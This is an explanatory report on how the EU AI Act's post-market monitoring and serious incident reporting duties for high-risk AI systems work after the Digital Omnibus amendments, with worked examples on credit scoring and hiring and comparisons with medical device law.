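# Post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act, and how they inform market surveillance

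## Who watches high-risk AI after release, and from when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest product rules cover high-risk AI systems, which either serve a sensitive purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, or form part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. Two of those rules concern systems already in use. Article 72 requires the provider, roughly the company that makes the system, to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience with the system after release to find anything that needs correcting. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death the system led to, to a public authority. In July 2026 the EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council,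 postponed most of the high-risk rules by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

### Checking products after they go on sale

Most products reach the EU market without prior approval from a public authority. The manufacturer checks the product against the legal requirements, a step called conformity assessment, and puts the CE marking on it. Some riskier products must also involve a notified body, an independent organisation that tests and certifies products. The AI Act follows the same pattern. Of the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, only biometrics, such as facial recognition, can currently require a notified body. This follows from recital 43, an explanatory paragraph of the amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of other Annex III systems assess their own systems.

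Market surveillance is the checking of products after release. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 lets national authorities demand information, inspect premises and open investigations on their own initiative. They can also order a company to correct a product, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it. For AI, a recall can mean disabling the system for its users, according to the definitions in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

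None of these powers helps with a fault that the authority has never heard of. An inspector can buy a toy and take it apart, but a program that ranks job applicants is harder to check. A bias against older applicants shows up only across hundreds of decisions, so an inspector who looked at one rejected application would probably find nothing odd. The employer and the software company hold the records of those decisions, so the authority depends on other people to alert it to the problem. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain under Article 85, as the European Commission noted in a presentation to national governments (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025). But a rejected applicant seldom knows how the program treated everybody else.

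Providers must report incidents because they are better placed than authorities to know how their systems perform after release. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the first aim of incident reporting is an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and major risks early. The second is to hold providers accountable for their systems after the sale.

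### The systems and the people responsible

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams or assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The second is to be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, when that law requires a third party to assess the product. Software that searches X-ray images for tumours is an example where the medical device rules require a notified body to assess it.

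The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. A provider who relies on the exemption must document why. An authority can later override that decision, and can fine a provider who used the exemption to get around the rules, as the Commission pointed out in the Council of the EU paper. Until an authority overrides the decision, nobody has to monitor the system or report on it under Articles 72 and 73. The Omnibus also narrowed the Annex I route, so a component that serves only convenience or performance is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

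The Act then divides responsibility between two main parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. For the CV program, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A hospital that builds its own X-ray software and puts it into service under its own name is both. The deployer usually sees the harm first, but the duties in Articles 72 and 73 fall mainly on the provider.

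On the public side, national market surveillance authorities check products already on the market. Member States had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities, but many were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for the Act as of summer 2026. Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania were among them, while Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent notifications that still awaited a final national decision.

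The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the other supervisor. Its original task was to supervise general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. The Omnibus also gave it exclusive competence over the providers of two groups of AI systems. The first group runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions that include Annex I products and critical infrastructure. The second forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. When the Commission proposed the change, it estimated that it would need 53 more full-time posts for this work, 15 of which it could fill internally, and that the Member States would need 117 posts in total if the work stayed with them.

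### Medical devices as a comparison

Nobody yet has experience of Articles 72 and 73 in practice, so the nearest guide is the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745. Device makers were already reporting serious incidents under the 1990s directives it replaced. Under the Regulation, *post-market surveillance* is the manufacturer's work of gathering experience with its device and looking for any need to correct it. The AI Act's definition of post-market monitoring closely follows this one. *Vigilance* is the system by which the manufacturer reports serious incidents and safety corrections to the authorities, and Article 73 is its counterpart for AI. A pacemaker maker is doing post-market surveillance when it studies battery complaints from hospitals, and vigilance when it notifies the national authority that a battery has failed and a patient has collapsed. *Market surveillance*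 is the authorities' own work under both laws.

### When the duties begin

Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Those sections contain the classification rules of Article 6, the technical requirements, and the general obligations of providers and deployers. Lawmakers said they acted because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

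Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, not Chapter III. The Omnibus does not list Chapter IX among the parts it postpones, and unlisted parts keep the general application date of 2 August 2026. It is therefore debatable whether the two duties already apply.

Read literally, the Act applies the monitoring and reporting duties from 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* shows that date at the top, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists post-market monitoring as in force since the same day. The drafting history gives this reading some support. For Annex I systems, the 2024 version of Article 113 postponed Article 6(1) and "the corresponding obligations" elsewhere in the Act, a phrase wide enough to include Chapter IX. The current version, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, names only three sections of Chapter III.

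The opposing argument is that the duties exist but nobody owes them yet. Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk AI systems, but only Article 6 can make a system high-risk, and it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission reasoned this way in December 2025, in its presentation in the Council of the EU paper. It wrote that duties outside the postponed sections "may already apply" but "do not yet have practical effect", because there is no one for them to bind. Its example was Article 86, on a person's right to an explanation of a decision, and it did not mention Articles 72 or 73. It was also defending a proposal with a flexible starting date, which the final law replaced with fixed dates. Neither point weakens the argument much, since the final law postpones the same three sections as the proposal.

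Later official pages tend to support the same reading. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates for serious incident reporting itself. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes account of the Omnibus, is less direct. It lists general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy as the subjects on which enforcement began in August 2026. High-risk systems are not on that list, though the page does not mention Articles 72 and 73 by number.

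The Commission's argument is better, and two other deadlines in the Omnibus fit it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the post-market monitoring plan, including a template that is now voluntary. That deadline makes sense as preparation for the Annex III date three months later, but on the literal view it falls thirteen months after the duty began. New rules for AI in machines, which must reflect Articles 72 and 73, have to apply by 2 August 2028, a date chosen, according to recital 42, to align with the start of the relevant high-risk rules. Only the Court of Justice of the EU could settle the question. In the meantime, an authority would struggle to fine a provider for a missing report and should not count on receiving many reports before December 2027.

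### Systems that stay outside

Even after those dates, many systems already on sale will be exempt from both duties. Article 111(2) applies the Act to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the cut-off. Under Recital 39, this exemption covers a type and model rather than individual copies, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy of a CV program in November 2027 can keep selling the same program to private employers for years with no duty to monitor it or report on it. A significant design change ends the exemption and triggers all the high-risk obligations, including conformity assessment.

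The cut-off date is unclear because Article 111(2) refers to the date of application of Chapter III, and different parts of that chapter start on different dates. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, takes the cut-off to move with the new deadlines, to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. This reading matches the purpose in recital 39. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still give 2 August 2026, which does not fit the amended article.

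How long the exemption will last is hard to predict for software updated every few weeks. Recital 39 protects a system whose design "remains unchanged", whereas the article tolerates changes short of significant ones. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system never went through that assessment, so there is no plan to compare the update with, and providers will have some reason to describe their updates as minor.

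Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The Commission's answers give 31 December 2030, which again differs from the amended text. AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems under Annex X have until 31 December 2030, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records.

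Articles 72 and 73 also do not apply to products under Section B of Annex I, which include cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment, because Article 2(2) exempts them from nearly all of the AI Act. The laws for those sectors are to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which do not cover monitoring or incident reporting. Medical devices remain in Section A, where the Act applies alongside the sector's own law. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent rules in Section A laws can limit particular AI Act obligations. It can do this only for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it cannot remove the obligations in Articles 72 and 73.

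Machinery was also in Section A until the Omnibus moved it to Section B. As a result, the maker of an industrial robot whose AI keeps it from striking workers will not have to monitor or report under the AI Act. The Commission must, however, add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, and these must reflect Articles 72 and 73. How closely they follow those articles will depend on delegated acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers in the law. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

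## The provider's monitoring system, its plan and the Commission template

Article 72 requires the provider to set up and document a post-market monitoring system. In the Act, this system is a set of activities, not a piece of software, so a dashboard that no one reviews would not be enough.

### What Article 72 requires

The monitoring must be proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks of the system, not to the size of the company. A three-person firm that sells credit scores to banks needs monitoring good enough for credit scoring. However, Article 17(2) lets the firm scale its quality management system to its size, provided the protection stays as rigorous. That system is the set of written procedures that includes monitoring.

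Under Article 72(2), the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Waiting for complaints is not active collection, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the system's scores are right.

The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, training data, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. If bank staff approve every score within two seconds, human oversight may be failing even though the scores are still accurate. The provider has a baseline for measuring accuracy, because Article 15(3) requires it to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

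Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, a bank might use one system to read an applicant's income from bank statements and another to turn that income into a score. If an update to the first system makes it miss freelance earnings, freelancers' scores will fall even though the scoring system has not changed. The scoring system's provider would not find this problem by testing only its own software.

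Article 72(2) excludes the "sensitive operational data" of police forces and other law enforcement deployers. According to the definition in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, this covers data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime, but only if disclosing the data could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A police force could probably still tell the provider of a facial recognition system how many matches its officers rejected last year. But the provider may never see the individual false matches, which would best explain what went wrong.

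### Where the data come from

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and Article 12 lists post-market monitoring among the purposes of these logs. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for credit scoring, because many borrowers who default do so later, and without the old log the provider cannot connect the default to the score.

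Deployers hold much of the other evidence. Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. The provider writes those instructions, so it can tell deployers what to look for, but the Act gives it no explicit right to demand their records. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and its component suppliers, but the Act has no matching rule for the provider's customers. A small software company will therefore have to negotiate for repayment data in its contracts with banks, which may refuse.

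Under Article 26(5), a bank fulfils its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. Doing so may not produce the figures the provider needs.

Testing for discrimination is also difficult because it can require data that privacy law protects, such as ethnic origin. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, under the same safeguards and only where strictly necessary.

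### A plan for a credit-scoring system

The provider must base its monitoring on a post-market monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must have it ready before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The Act does not list what the plan must contain.

Suppose a software company sells banks a system that estimates how likely a consumer is to default within twelve months. Its plan might include the checks below. The thresholds are illustrative because the Act sets none.

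| Measure | Data source | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the mix of applicants (population stability index) | System logs, monthly | Above 0.25 | Provider's analysts look for the cause within two weeks |
| Actual defaults compared with predicted defaults, by score band | Banks' repayment records, quarterly | Actual defaults a fifth above prediction in any band | Provider's head of modelling decides whether to recalibrate |
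| Approval rates of women and men with similar finances | Banks' lending decisions, quarterly | Gap of 5 percentage points in two successive quarters | Provider's compliance officer opens an investigation |
| Scores that bank staff override | Banks' logs, monthly | Twice the usual rate | Bank's oversight manager informs the provider |

The population stability index is a common measure in the credit industry. For each score band, the provider takes the share of applicants now (*a*) and the share when it tested the system (*e*), then adds up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) across the bands. If the lowest band has grown from 30% to 55% of applicants, while the middle band has shrunk from 50% to 35% and the top band from 20% to 10%, the index is about 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a major shift. Such a shift shows that the people applying now differ from those on whom the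 provider tested the system, but it does not prove that the scores are wrong. The provider can calculate the index every month, while the repayment data take a year to arrive.

Even then, the repayment data cover only people who received a loan, so they can't show whether the system wrongly rejected reliable borrowers. A bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay, but it would have to accept some losses. The gap matters even more if the system keeps learning from approved loans, because its past rejections then affect what it learns. Article 15(4) requires providers of such systems to address these feedback loops.

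Suppose the gap between women and men reaches six points for two quarters. The compliance officer investigates and finds that the system underrates income from part-time work, which more women than men do. Article 9 requires the provider to use monitoring data to evaluate risks it had not identified, so it includes this finding in its risk management and may add new safeguards. If the provider has reason to think that the system no longer complies with the Act, Article 20(1) requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the banks.

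Retraining a model to correct the system may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned the change in the original assessment. A provider that expects to recalibrate every year should therefore describe this from the start.

### How the template became voluntary

The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a template for the plan and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. It had to do so in an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of Member States votes. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argued in its *Digital simplification package* (2025) that a uniform template would stop providers from fitting plans to their own systems and risks. It also complained that companies have very little say in how the Commission drafts implementing acts.

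In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the binding template, and the deadline for adopting it passed while lawmakers were negotiating. Article 72(3) now requires guidance, "including a template", by 2 September 2027. Only recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus on AI uses the word "voluntary". According to the recital, the change is meant partly to let providers tailor monitoring to their organisation, and uniform conditions should exist only where strictly necessary.

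France wanted to keep the implementing acts. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), it argued that involving Member States early reduces the risk of "divergent interpretations" and later revisions. It lost on that point, but the final article includes wording France suggested, which obliges the Commission to take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the Member States sit.

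Malta and Slovenia were more worried about timing. The draft they commented on set 2 December 2027 as the date for the guidance, the day the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. Both asked for June 2027, and Malta pointed out that the original Act had left six months between the template and the rules. The final date for the guidance leaves three months before the rules apply.

Without a binding template, authorities will find plans harder to compare. One credit-scoring provider might count a default after 30 days of missed payments and another after 90, so their error rates would mean different things. A binding template would have solved only part of this problem, because the Commission would also have to define common measures for credit, hiring and every other use. But it could at least have required every provider to state the same basic facts, such as how many people the system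 had scored and how often staff overrode it. The flexibility argument is weak for such facts, because any provider could record them, however it is organised.

No draft of the template appears to be public as of early December 2026. The form in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) is for incident reports, not monitoring plans.

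European technical standards could fill some of the gap, but they are late too. In its revised request, the Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver them by August 2025. DIGITALEUROPE reported in June 2025 that the drafting committee did not expect the full set before December 2026. The standard closest to this subject is prEN 18286, on quality management, which went out for public comment in October 2025.

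### Adding AI to existing monitoring

Article 72(4) lets makers of products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, add the elements the AI Act requires to the monitoring system and plan they already have under other laws, if this gives equivalent protection. Financial institutions that provide credit-scoring systems have the same choice. A bank that builds its own scoring model can therefore extend its existing model checks, but an independent software company that sells to banks cannot use this option.

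Under Article 17(4), a bank that complies with financial services law is treated as meeting most of the AI Act's quality management rules, but it must still meet those on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Its existing checks may predict its own losses well but tell it little about unfair rejections.

Article 72(4) also contains what looks like a drafting leftover. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* shows that the paragraph still describes providers as integrating the elements "using the template", although the template is now voluntary. Under a literal reading, a bank that chose integration would have to use a form that its competitors could ignore. That would be odd in a paragraph meant to reduce burdens, and recital 41 supports the opposite reading. The better reading is that the template is optional here too, and the Commission could confirm this in its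 guidance.

### What authorities learn without a serious incident

The Act does not require providers to send monitoring results to an authority at regular intervals. For most Annex III systems, no notified body reads the plan either. The credit-scoring plan above could therefore go unread outside the company for years.

Market surveillance authorities can ask for the monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Providers must keep that documentation available for ten years, and Article 74(12) gives the authorities full access to it and to the data sets used in development. On a reasoned request, the provider must also hand over the logs it controls and any information needed to demonstrate conformity. An authority should ask for the monitoring results as well as the plan, because the plan shows only what the provider intended to check. The provider must document the data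 it collects, so a lack of monitoring records would itself be evidence of a breach.

Under Article 20(2), a provider that learns its system presents a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1) must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority without waiting to be asked. Such a risk is roughly a potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. The provider must investigate together with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem, and must also inform any notified body that certified the system.

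This duty can begin before anyone is harmed. In the credit example, the provider might discover the error with part-time income while testing an update that one bank has installed but not yet used for lending. If the error creates a risk of discrimination, the provider must notify the authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. Once women have been refused loans because of the error, the provider must also consider whether a serious incident has occurred.

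Article 20(2) has weaknesses as a source of information because it sets no deadline in days, prescribes no form, and leaves the provider to judge whether the risk is high enough. If a breach creates no such risk, as when the instructions omit an accuracy figure, the provider must correct the system and inform its customers but need not inform the authority.

Under Article 26(5), a bank deploying the system that has reason to think it may present such a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. This protects applicants, but it gives a bank that depends on the system a reason to hope the problem is minor.

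### Periodic reports on medical devices

Medical device manufacturers follow similar monitoring rules but have to write up the results. Like Article 72 of the AI Act, Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires active and systematic data collection throughout the product's lifetime. It goes further than Article 72 on how manufacturers must use the data, which includes updating the benefit-risk assessment, the instructions and the clinical evaluation. Article 84 requires a monitoring plan, and Annex III of that Regulation lists what the plan must contain, including suitable indicators and threshold values, methods for investigating complaints, and procedures for starting corrective action. The AI Act contains no comparable list.

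The type of report depends on the device's risk class. In the Regulation as adopted in 2017, manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices, class I, write a post-market surveillance report under Article 85, update it when necessary and give it to the authority on request. For all higher classes, Article 86 requires a periodic safety update report, which the manufacturer updates at least every two years for class IIa and at least every year for classes IIb and III. The report summarises the surveillance data and any corrective action, and gives the conclusions on benefits and risks, the sales volume and an estimate of how many people use the device.

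The sales and usage figures are the most important information an authority would lack under the AI Act. Ten complaints suggest a much bigger problem if the system scored a thousand people than if it scored a million. Regular reports also make a company's silence easier to interpret. A notified body can see when a device maker's report is overdue, but if a credit-scoring provider sends nothing, the authority cannot tell whether the system works well or nobody is checking it.

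Manufacturers of class III and implantable devices submit these reports electronically to their notified body, which adds an evaluation that authorities can see. For other devices that need a report, the manufacturer gives it to the notified body, and the authority receives it only on request. The main difference from the AI Act is therefore that an independent expert regularly sees the results. Applying the device rules to credit scoring or hiring would mean finding another independent reviewer, since most Annex III systems have no notified body.

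DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* describes the AI Act as a new layer on top of the device rules for AI-based medical devices. A company that makes tumour-detection software can use Article 72(4) to add AI-specific monitoring to its surveillance plan, such as checking whether the software misses more tumours on images from one brand of scanner. Missed tumours concern the device's safety and performance, so those results also belong in the periodic safety update report, where the notified body will see them.

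## What must be reported, and by what deadline

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction counts as a "serious incident" if the AI system thereby causes at least one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
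- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73(7) required the Commission to publish guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. The AI Office called the draft a working document that does not prejudge the final decision (European Commission, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*). The questionnaire allowed 500 characters to explain a disagreement. Because of such limits, Pandit (2025) published a longer version of one research group's answers in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*.

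The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft that month, and no final version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

### Incidents, malfunctions and their causes

The Act does not define "incident", but the European Commission's draft guidance describes one as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to meet the performance described in the technical documentation. The Commission does not strictly distinguish between the two, and its examples include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the four harms.

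The word "deviation" does not describe a system well when it does what it learned to do. A hiring tool trained on a company's past decisions may reject women and still reach its declared accuracy, if that figure measures agreement with those decisions. The draft lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender as a reportable case, with no exception for systems that meet their specification, although the provider could argue that nothing deviated or malfunctioned.

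For causation, the Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the incident. A likely link is enough, and it can be indirect, as when a doctor misses an illness because software rated the patient low risk, or an employer reads only the CVs that a biased tool has passed. The provider is not excused from reporting just because a human made the final decision.

The Commission excludes harm from unexpected user errors or from misuse that the provider could not reasonably foresee. Harm caused by a recruiter trusting the tool too much would probably not be excluded, since Article 14 of the Act specifically warns of over-reliance on AI output.

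The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, called the mix of "likely" and "indirect" causes confusing in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) and asked for numerical criteria. Suppose a tool passes 30 of every 100 men but only 15 of every 100 equally qualified women. Without the bias, about 15 more women would have passed, so the chance that bias caused any one of the 85 rejections is only about 18%. A provider that studied a single complaint might conclude that bias probably did not cause the rejection, even though the figures for the whole group leave little doubt that the tool is biased. For discrimination, the provider should therefore apply the causation test to the group.

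*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a different criticism, that the draft assumes a single system and a single failure, although serious harm can arise when several AI systems react to each other. The Commission's test can handle two systems if the harm needed both, but it works less well if either was enough. For example, if a recruitment agency's tool and an employer's tool would each have rejected the same woman, she would still have been rejected if only one had been used, so neither seems to be the cause.

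Two of the examples are fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany and the automated trading behind the 2010 "Flash Crash". Annex III does not list either use as high-risk, so better guidance would not bring them under Article 73.

### Harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment

The Commission adapted its list of serious health harms from guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, impairment of a body function, a hospital stay, and psychological illness that stops a person from carrying out significant daily activities. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises the Act's definition for leaving developers without a measurable threshold for serious harm to health. The list partly answers this, since a hospital stay is easy to recognise, though a software company may not hear about one unless the hospital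 tells it.

A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident. The Commission treats a disruption as serious if, for example, it threatens lives or interrupts social and economic activity. It may be irreversible if the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure, cannot restore essential records, or loses a substation that would take years to replace. A day-long city blackout caused by an AI system would therefore probably not qualify, unless it also caused another of the listed harms. Reports of infrastructure disruption will be rare anyway, because the Commission reads Article 73(9) as limiting most reports on infrastructure systems to infringements of rights.

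The Commission considers damage to property serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a lift that cost €80,000, the damage should exceed €4,000 and must also put the lift out of use. The percentage works less well for expensive property. If the lift's AI safety component fails and starts a fire in a €20 million office building, €900,000 of damage to the building would still fall below the minimum. The Commission also lists factors such as cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods, but does not explain whether they can outweigh the 5% figure.

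The draft gives no figure for environmental damage. It refers to two EU directives and lists factors such as the extent of the damage, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

### Infringements of fundamental rights

Article 3(49) uses the word "serious" for the other three kinds of harm but not for infringements of rights. The European Commission nevertheless wants reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

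The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. This concern is reasonable because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, so if the Act's definition is read literally, a hiring tool that malfunctions and sends one applicant's CV to the wrong manager may have caused a serious incident. The software trade association BSA (2025) also wants reports limited to serious infringements, and warned that a system full of minor alerts would become "noisy, costly, and less capable of spotting the serious incidents".

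The legal basis for the limit is weaker. The Commission says that the words "intended to protect fundamental rights" call for a narrow reading, but they identify which laws count, not how serious a breach must be. It also relies on Article 73 covering only serious incidents, but Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" without setting any further condition for breaches of those laws.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines both an "AI incident" and a more severe "serious AI incident". Its definition of an AI incident, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) presents alongside the Act's definition, covers any breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. For a serious AI incident, the breach must be serious. The Act's wording on rights is therefore close to the OECD's lower category, while its wording on the other harms matches the higher one.

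The lawmakers may have left the word out by mistake, but the Commission cannot add it through guidance because only an amending law can change the definition. The Court of Justice has the final say on what the definition means. AFME raised a related objection, fearing that the guidance might indirectly amend employment and data protection law.

AFME also pointed out that the draft sets no numerical threshold for "large scale" and elsewhere seems to cover single cases. One of the Commission's examples of indirect causation is a single person refused a loan because of a wrong credit score.

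The scale requirement is harder to defend than the significance requirement. Suppose the police hold a man for a week because a facial recognition system misidentified him. This gravely interferes with his liberty, but the provider would not have to report it under the draft because it affects only one person. The same fault could lead to another arrest next month. If the test required either severity or scale, the provider would have to report this case but still not the misdirected CV.

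Numerical thresholds would make the test easier to apply. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for the financial sector, whose criteria include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. The thresholds in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) leave out many harmful events. For discrimination, a percentage would work better than a fixed number, because a tool that rejects every woman at a small company may affect only a few dozen people.

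Even if a number were set, the provider would have to decide whether someone had broken the law, which courts can take years to settle. Until the Court of Justice rules, a provider that finds a grave but isolated infringement would be safer reporting it. The draft gives no legal protection to a provider that follows the Commission's reading, although an authority could hardly justify fining it heavily for doing so.

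### Two, ten or fifteen days

The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident. It falls to 10 days for a death and two days for an irreversible infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the same schedule applies to providers that report to the AI Office.

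These deadlines are outer limits. The Act's text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. Article 73(5) lets the provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later, so an unfinished investigation does not justify missing the deadline.

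A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests across borders. Article 3(61) describes two situations:

- The breach harms, or is likely to harm, people in at least two Member States other than the one where it originated or took place, where the provider is based or, if the deployer committed the breach, where the deployer is based.
- The same operator commits breaches with common features at the same time in at least three Member States.

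The text has neither "and" nor "or" between the two situations. The EU's consumer enforcement law, Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, uses "or" in a similar definition, which suggests that either situation is enough.

In the Commission's view, the two-day deadline applies to a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. Providers would therefore not have to report breaches that are only likely to cause harm, even though the definition of a widespread infringement includes them. This reading fits Article 73(3), which shortens the deadline for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", because paragraph 1 covers only serious incidents.

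Under the Commission's narrow reading, only large-scale rights infringements are reportable. Many of these will involve tools sold in several countries, so providers will often have two days to report them instead of 15.

The reporting form is meant to standardise what authorities receive. AFME suggested adding the reference numbers of reports made under other laws so that authorities could link the reports. It also wanted a secure way to attach evidence such as logs and model versions, which would help an authority check the provider's account of a fault.

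### An example with a hiring tool

Under Article 26(5), deployers that identify a serious incident must "immediately" inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. An employer that finds on 1 March that its hiring tool rejects women, and tells the provider on 4 March, is therefore two days late. The provider's own deadline depends on whether it runs from when the employer became aware or when the provider did.

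| Type of incident | If the employer's awareness counts | If the provider's awareness counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rights infringement (15 days) | 16 March | 19 March |
| Widespread infringement (2 days) | 3 March | 6 March |

EU rules on time limits can move these dates slightly when a weekend or public holiday intervenes.

The Commission's draft supports both columns. Under paragraph 22, the two days for infrastructure run from when the "provider/deployer" became aware, whereas paragraph 38 gives all three deadlines and mentions only the provider. The Act's own phrase, "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer", could mean whichever of them knew first or whichever of them has to report.

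The second meaning is better, because Article 73(5) uses the same phrase for whoever submits an incomplete first report, which can only be the party doing the reporting. A deployer takes on that role if it cannot reach the provider, which the Commission would assume after 24 hours without an answer. The first meaning would also lead to an absurd result, because the deadline for a widespread infringement would pass on 3 March, a day before the provider heard of the problem. The provider in this example should have until 19 March, or 6 March if the infringement is widespread. Until the Commission corrects the draft, a cautious provider would still aim for 16 March and require its customers by contract to pass on incidents within a day.

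The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) asked why deployers get 24 hours to report when providers get 15 days. One answer is that the deployer only has to pass on what it has seen, while the provider has to look for the cause. AFME proposed that deployers should not have to report if the provider does. This would save paperwork, but the authority would lose an early warning that does not depend on the provider.

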